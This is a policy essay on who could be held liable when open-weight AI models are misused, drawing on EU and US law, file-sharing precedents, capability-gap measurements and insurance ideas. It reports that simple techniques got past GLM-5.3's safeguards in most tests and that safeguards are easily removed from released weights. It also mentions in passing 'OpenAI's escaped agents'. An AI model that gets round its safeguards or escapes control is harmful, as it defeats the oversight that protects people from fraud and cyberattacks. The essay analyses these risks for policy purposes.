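| Possible defendant | What it could have done | Why the teacher may get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Made the safeguards harder to remove, or kept the weights private | Its assets are in China, and negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss |
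| The anonymous user | Left the safeguards in place | She can't identify the user, who may have no money anyway |
| The website | Removed the altered model | Section 230 may protect it from claims over what users upload |
| The gang | Not committed the crime | It is out of reach |

She would also have to find out which model the gang used, and no provider has a record of it.

A lab's main chance to take care is before it publishes the weights. In August 2026, Zhipu said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The extra work doesn't seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got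 past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other Chinese open-weight models.

### What American and European law say

American law has no general exemption for open models, but it may still treat them leniently. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, lists several defences that developers can raise: the limits on claims for financial loss, the liability disclaimers in almost all open-source licences, and the argument that they had no control over what people did with the model. It concludes that the most irreversible kind of openness "may carry the least legal risk".

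An open-weight model's licence is a weaker defence than it looks, because a scam victim never agreed to it. The developer has a stronger argument that it no longer controls the model, although a court could decide that giving up control was itself careless. If a company hosts its model instead, its logs and safety tests can be used as evidence against it. Present law may therefore give companies a small reason to publish a model rather than host it.

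Congress or a state could change this, but restrictions on publishing weights might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In the 1990s, courts treated encryption source code as protected speech. Legal scholars disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to model weights, and Rozenshtein has argued that there is no general right to distribute them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop and supply outside commercial activity, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025). The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A student who gives away a model is probably exempt, but a company that puts the same model in a paid app is not. Supplying software in return for users' personal data can also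 count as commercial, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024).

A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is harder to classify. Its model may not be open-source in the directive's sense. The text that the European Commission quotes describes software with openly shared source code that anyone can use, modify and redistribute, and many developers publish weights but keep much of the rest private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

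Anyone who "substantially modifies a product outside of the manufacturer's control" may also be liable under the directive, according to Mondaq's *Will the EU's New Product Liability Directive Result in an Expanded Definition*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that a substantial change can also bring an older product under the new rules. Someone who strips the safeguards from a 2025 model in 2027 could therefore be liable, even if the original developer is not. This puts responsibility on the right person, but that person is often the hardest to find. The directive also wouldn't help most scam victims, because it excludes purely financial loss.

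The EU's AI Act, which sets safety duties but does not compensate victims, also leaves out most modifiers. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) therefore recommends first requiring original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, and regulating modifiers directly only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

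### The file-sharing precedent

Music companies faced a similar problem 25 years ago. Napster ran a central index of the songs on its users' computers, but the songs went directly from one user to another. In 2001 a federal appeals court found Napster probably liable for its users' copying, because it knew about the copying and could block the people responsible. The service shut down that July.

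Users moved to programs such as Grokster, which had no central index of its own. Its maker argued that it could neither see nor stop the copying, and the lower courts agreed. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company because it had encouraged people to infringe copyright, partly by courting former Napster users. The Court added that a failure to filter would not have been enough by itself. By that standard, someone who advertises a model for fraud is likely to be liable, but a developer that publishes a general-purpose model with weak safeguards may not be.

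File sharers increasingly used BitTorrent, a public method of exchanging files that no company controls. The music and film industries could still go after websites that helped people find the files, but new sites replaced them.

Studies disagree about how much total copying fell:

- After record companies began suing individual users in 2003, the Pew Internet Project's surveys found that the share of American internet users who downloaded music had dropped from 29% to 14% within months. But Karagiannis and colleagues measured internet traffic in *Is P2P Dying or Just Hiding?* (2004) and found no decline in file sharing. Some people had probably stopped admitting to it.
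- A court order shut down LimeWire, another file-sharing program, in October 2010. The research firm NPD estimated that 9% of American internet users got music from file-sharing services at the end of that year, compared with 16% three years earlier. Legal music services had also improved in the meantime.
- In *Catch Me If You Can* (2018), Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert studied the 2011 closure of kino.to, a large German site for pirated films. Piracy fell only briefly because users found other sites, and few of them switched to legal ones.
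- Danaher and Smith's *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014) found that closing Megaupload, a file-hosting service, raised two film studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%.

The last two cases involved criminal investigations, so they are weaker evidence about liability. Overall, legal action seems to have discouraged some casual users without coming close to ending copying.

AI differs from file sharing in two ways that make liability more promising. A pirated song is about as good as the original, but an open-weight model is usually worse than the best hosted one. New songs reached BitTorrent whether or not anyone funded BitTorrent, while a new leading model needs a developer with a lot of money. If every rich developer stopped publishing weights, the old models would still circulate, but they would gradually fall behind.

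### Two views of developer liability

AI Frontiers argues that liability for misuse would discourage open releases, because open developers can't monitor and restrict their users as hosted providers can. Opponents of liability also argue that it would lead hosted providers to refuse more requests, which would push criminals towards open-weight models that nobody monitors. This would punish the companies best able to detect misuse, and investigators would lose evidence, as they did when sex adverts moved from Backpage to foreign sites.

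The arguments that liability would suppress open models and that it would send criminals to them could both be right if American companies stopped publishing weights and Chinese companies didn't. That would leave honest users with fewer models to choose from without keeping the best ones from criminals.

In *Tainted Source Code*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2025) argues that openness should not give developers immunity from liability. He acknowledges that suing over open-source software is difficult because contributors are often unpaid, scattered and anonymous. But people who donate food or blood don't automatically escape liability for harm, and legislatures have given them only limited protection. American federal law, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm.

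Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Courts once protected charities from lawsuits because of their good works, an idea the essay calls discredited. Public benefit doesn't remove the need for due care. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, agrees that open and proprietary models should meet the same standards but proposes a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research.

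Choi is right that giving something away is a poor reason for immunity, especially when the donor is a large company with commercial motives. The food comparison is less helpful on misuse, because contaminated food harms the person who eats it, while a misused model usually harms someone else through a criminal's choice. A court would still have to decide what care a developer owes to strangers.

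Developers can exercise care when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. They could test the model with its safeguards removed, give outside experts early access, and keep the weights private if the risk is too high. AI Frontiers opposes broad liability but would accept a requirement for outside tests and a documented release decision if necessary. Those documents would also help a court judge whether the developer had been careful, so supporters and opponents of broad liability have some common ground.

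However, the commentary's view of the risk is out of date. In August 2025 it said that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. But openness also has benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier version, to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

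Even if courts reviewed release decisions, victims would struggle to prove that a particular release caused their loss. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, almost a month after a stronger Chinese model became available. If a criminal used Ergo, Amazon could argue that the same crime would have happened without it. Liability therefore matters most when a release makes criminals more capable than any earlier open-weight model did, and most of those releases now come from China.

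### How far behind open models are

The capability gap between hosted and open-weight models limits how much harm can move to the open-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap by finding when a publicly available hosted model first reached the open model's score on a general test. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* gives the average gap for the first months of 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI consider only hacking.

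| What was measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, China | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, United States | 177 days |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available at the time | 4 months on average |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2, China | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3, China | 6 to 7 months |

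These lags change constantly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. If all American companies had stopped publishing weights, the best open-weight model would still be 93 days behind.

AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks. One simulation requires a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier, and on the company simulation, about as well as those released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show how often a real attack would succeed.

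Open models can also be much cheaper. A full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the hosted Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude attempt, a criminal could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not get as far, but a criminal who can try many targets may need only a few successes.

The effect of open-weight models' lag behind the latest models depends on the crime. Romance scammers gain little from the latest model, so almost all of their misuse could move to open-weight models. If difficult hacking moves, it should be less damaging for a while.

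Suppose, using invented figures, that a new hacking ability would cause $10 million of damage a month if anyone could use it. Liability makes hosted providers block it completely, which prevents $60 million of damage before an open-weight model catches up six months later. After that, the damage is $3 million a month if software companies have fixed 70% of the weaknesses, and the full $10 million if they have fixed none. So for hacking, the benefit of liability depends heavily on how many weaknesses defenders fix during the delay.

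Anthropic tried to give defenders this kind of head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and initially offered only to trusted security teams. Those teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a published fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

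The measured capability gap also overstates what some criminals lose by switching to open-weight models, because it does not account for refusals. If a hosted model refuses to write an attack and a weaker open-weight one complies, the weaker model is more useful to the criminal. Stricter safeguards on hosted models could therefore reduce total harm and still make open-weight models more popular with criminals.

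The gap is wider for people who want to run a model on their own computer. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary graphics card has. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for such a card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A criminal who wants something newer usually has to rent computers or pay a company that runs the model.

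### Hosts, insurers and compensation funds

Companies that run open-weight models for customers may be better targets for liability than the developers, because they can see requests and close accounts, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. Companies that only rent out computers usually see much less. Making model hosts liable would cover some of the misuse that moves away from the big hosted providers, although criminals could still use a foreign service or buy their own hardware.

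Websites that distribute models have less control, because they can't see what people do with a model after downloading it. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, but warn that this might discourage firms from providing essential services. A duty to remove a model after a specific complaint would carry less of that risk. It makes most sense for models with an obviously harmful purpose, such as copying one woman's likeness. When a large model-sharing site banned models of real people, users copied only about one in seven of the banned models to another host.

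The same approach would work less well against a popular general-purpose model. In late February 2023, Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on BitTorrent. Removing a model from the main websites might still deter beginners, as closing file-sharing services seems to have done.

Compulsory insurance is one way to cover harm caused by developers who could not pay for it themselves. It would also give insurers a reason to check a model's safeguards before its release. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the premium would have to be at least $1 million, which is trivial for Amazon but could be unaffordable for a university lab. An insurer can't order improvements once the weights are public, so it would have to set a premium in advance that covers years of misuse.

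Some insurers don't want to cover AI-related claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude such claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Specialist insurers may offer this cover instead. If they don't, an insurance requirement would effectively ban any developer that can't cover its own losses from publishing weights, and foreign developers could ignore the requirement.

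A compensation fund could pay victims even when the developer can't be found. If hosted providers financed it in proportion to their revenue, they would be paying for crimes committed with open-weight models, and any resulting price increase would give customers another reason to switch to those models. A levy on AI chips would be fairer, because hosted and open-weight developers both need chips, though it would be hard to collect abroad.

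Either levy would mostly shift losses rather than prevent crime, since a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. The fund would also have to decide which victims qualify, and few people can prove that a scammer used AI. Covering every scam victim would avoid that problem, but AI companies would then pay for many scams that did not involve AI.
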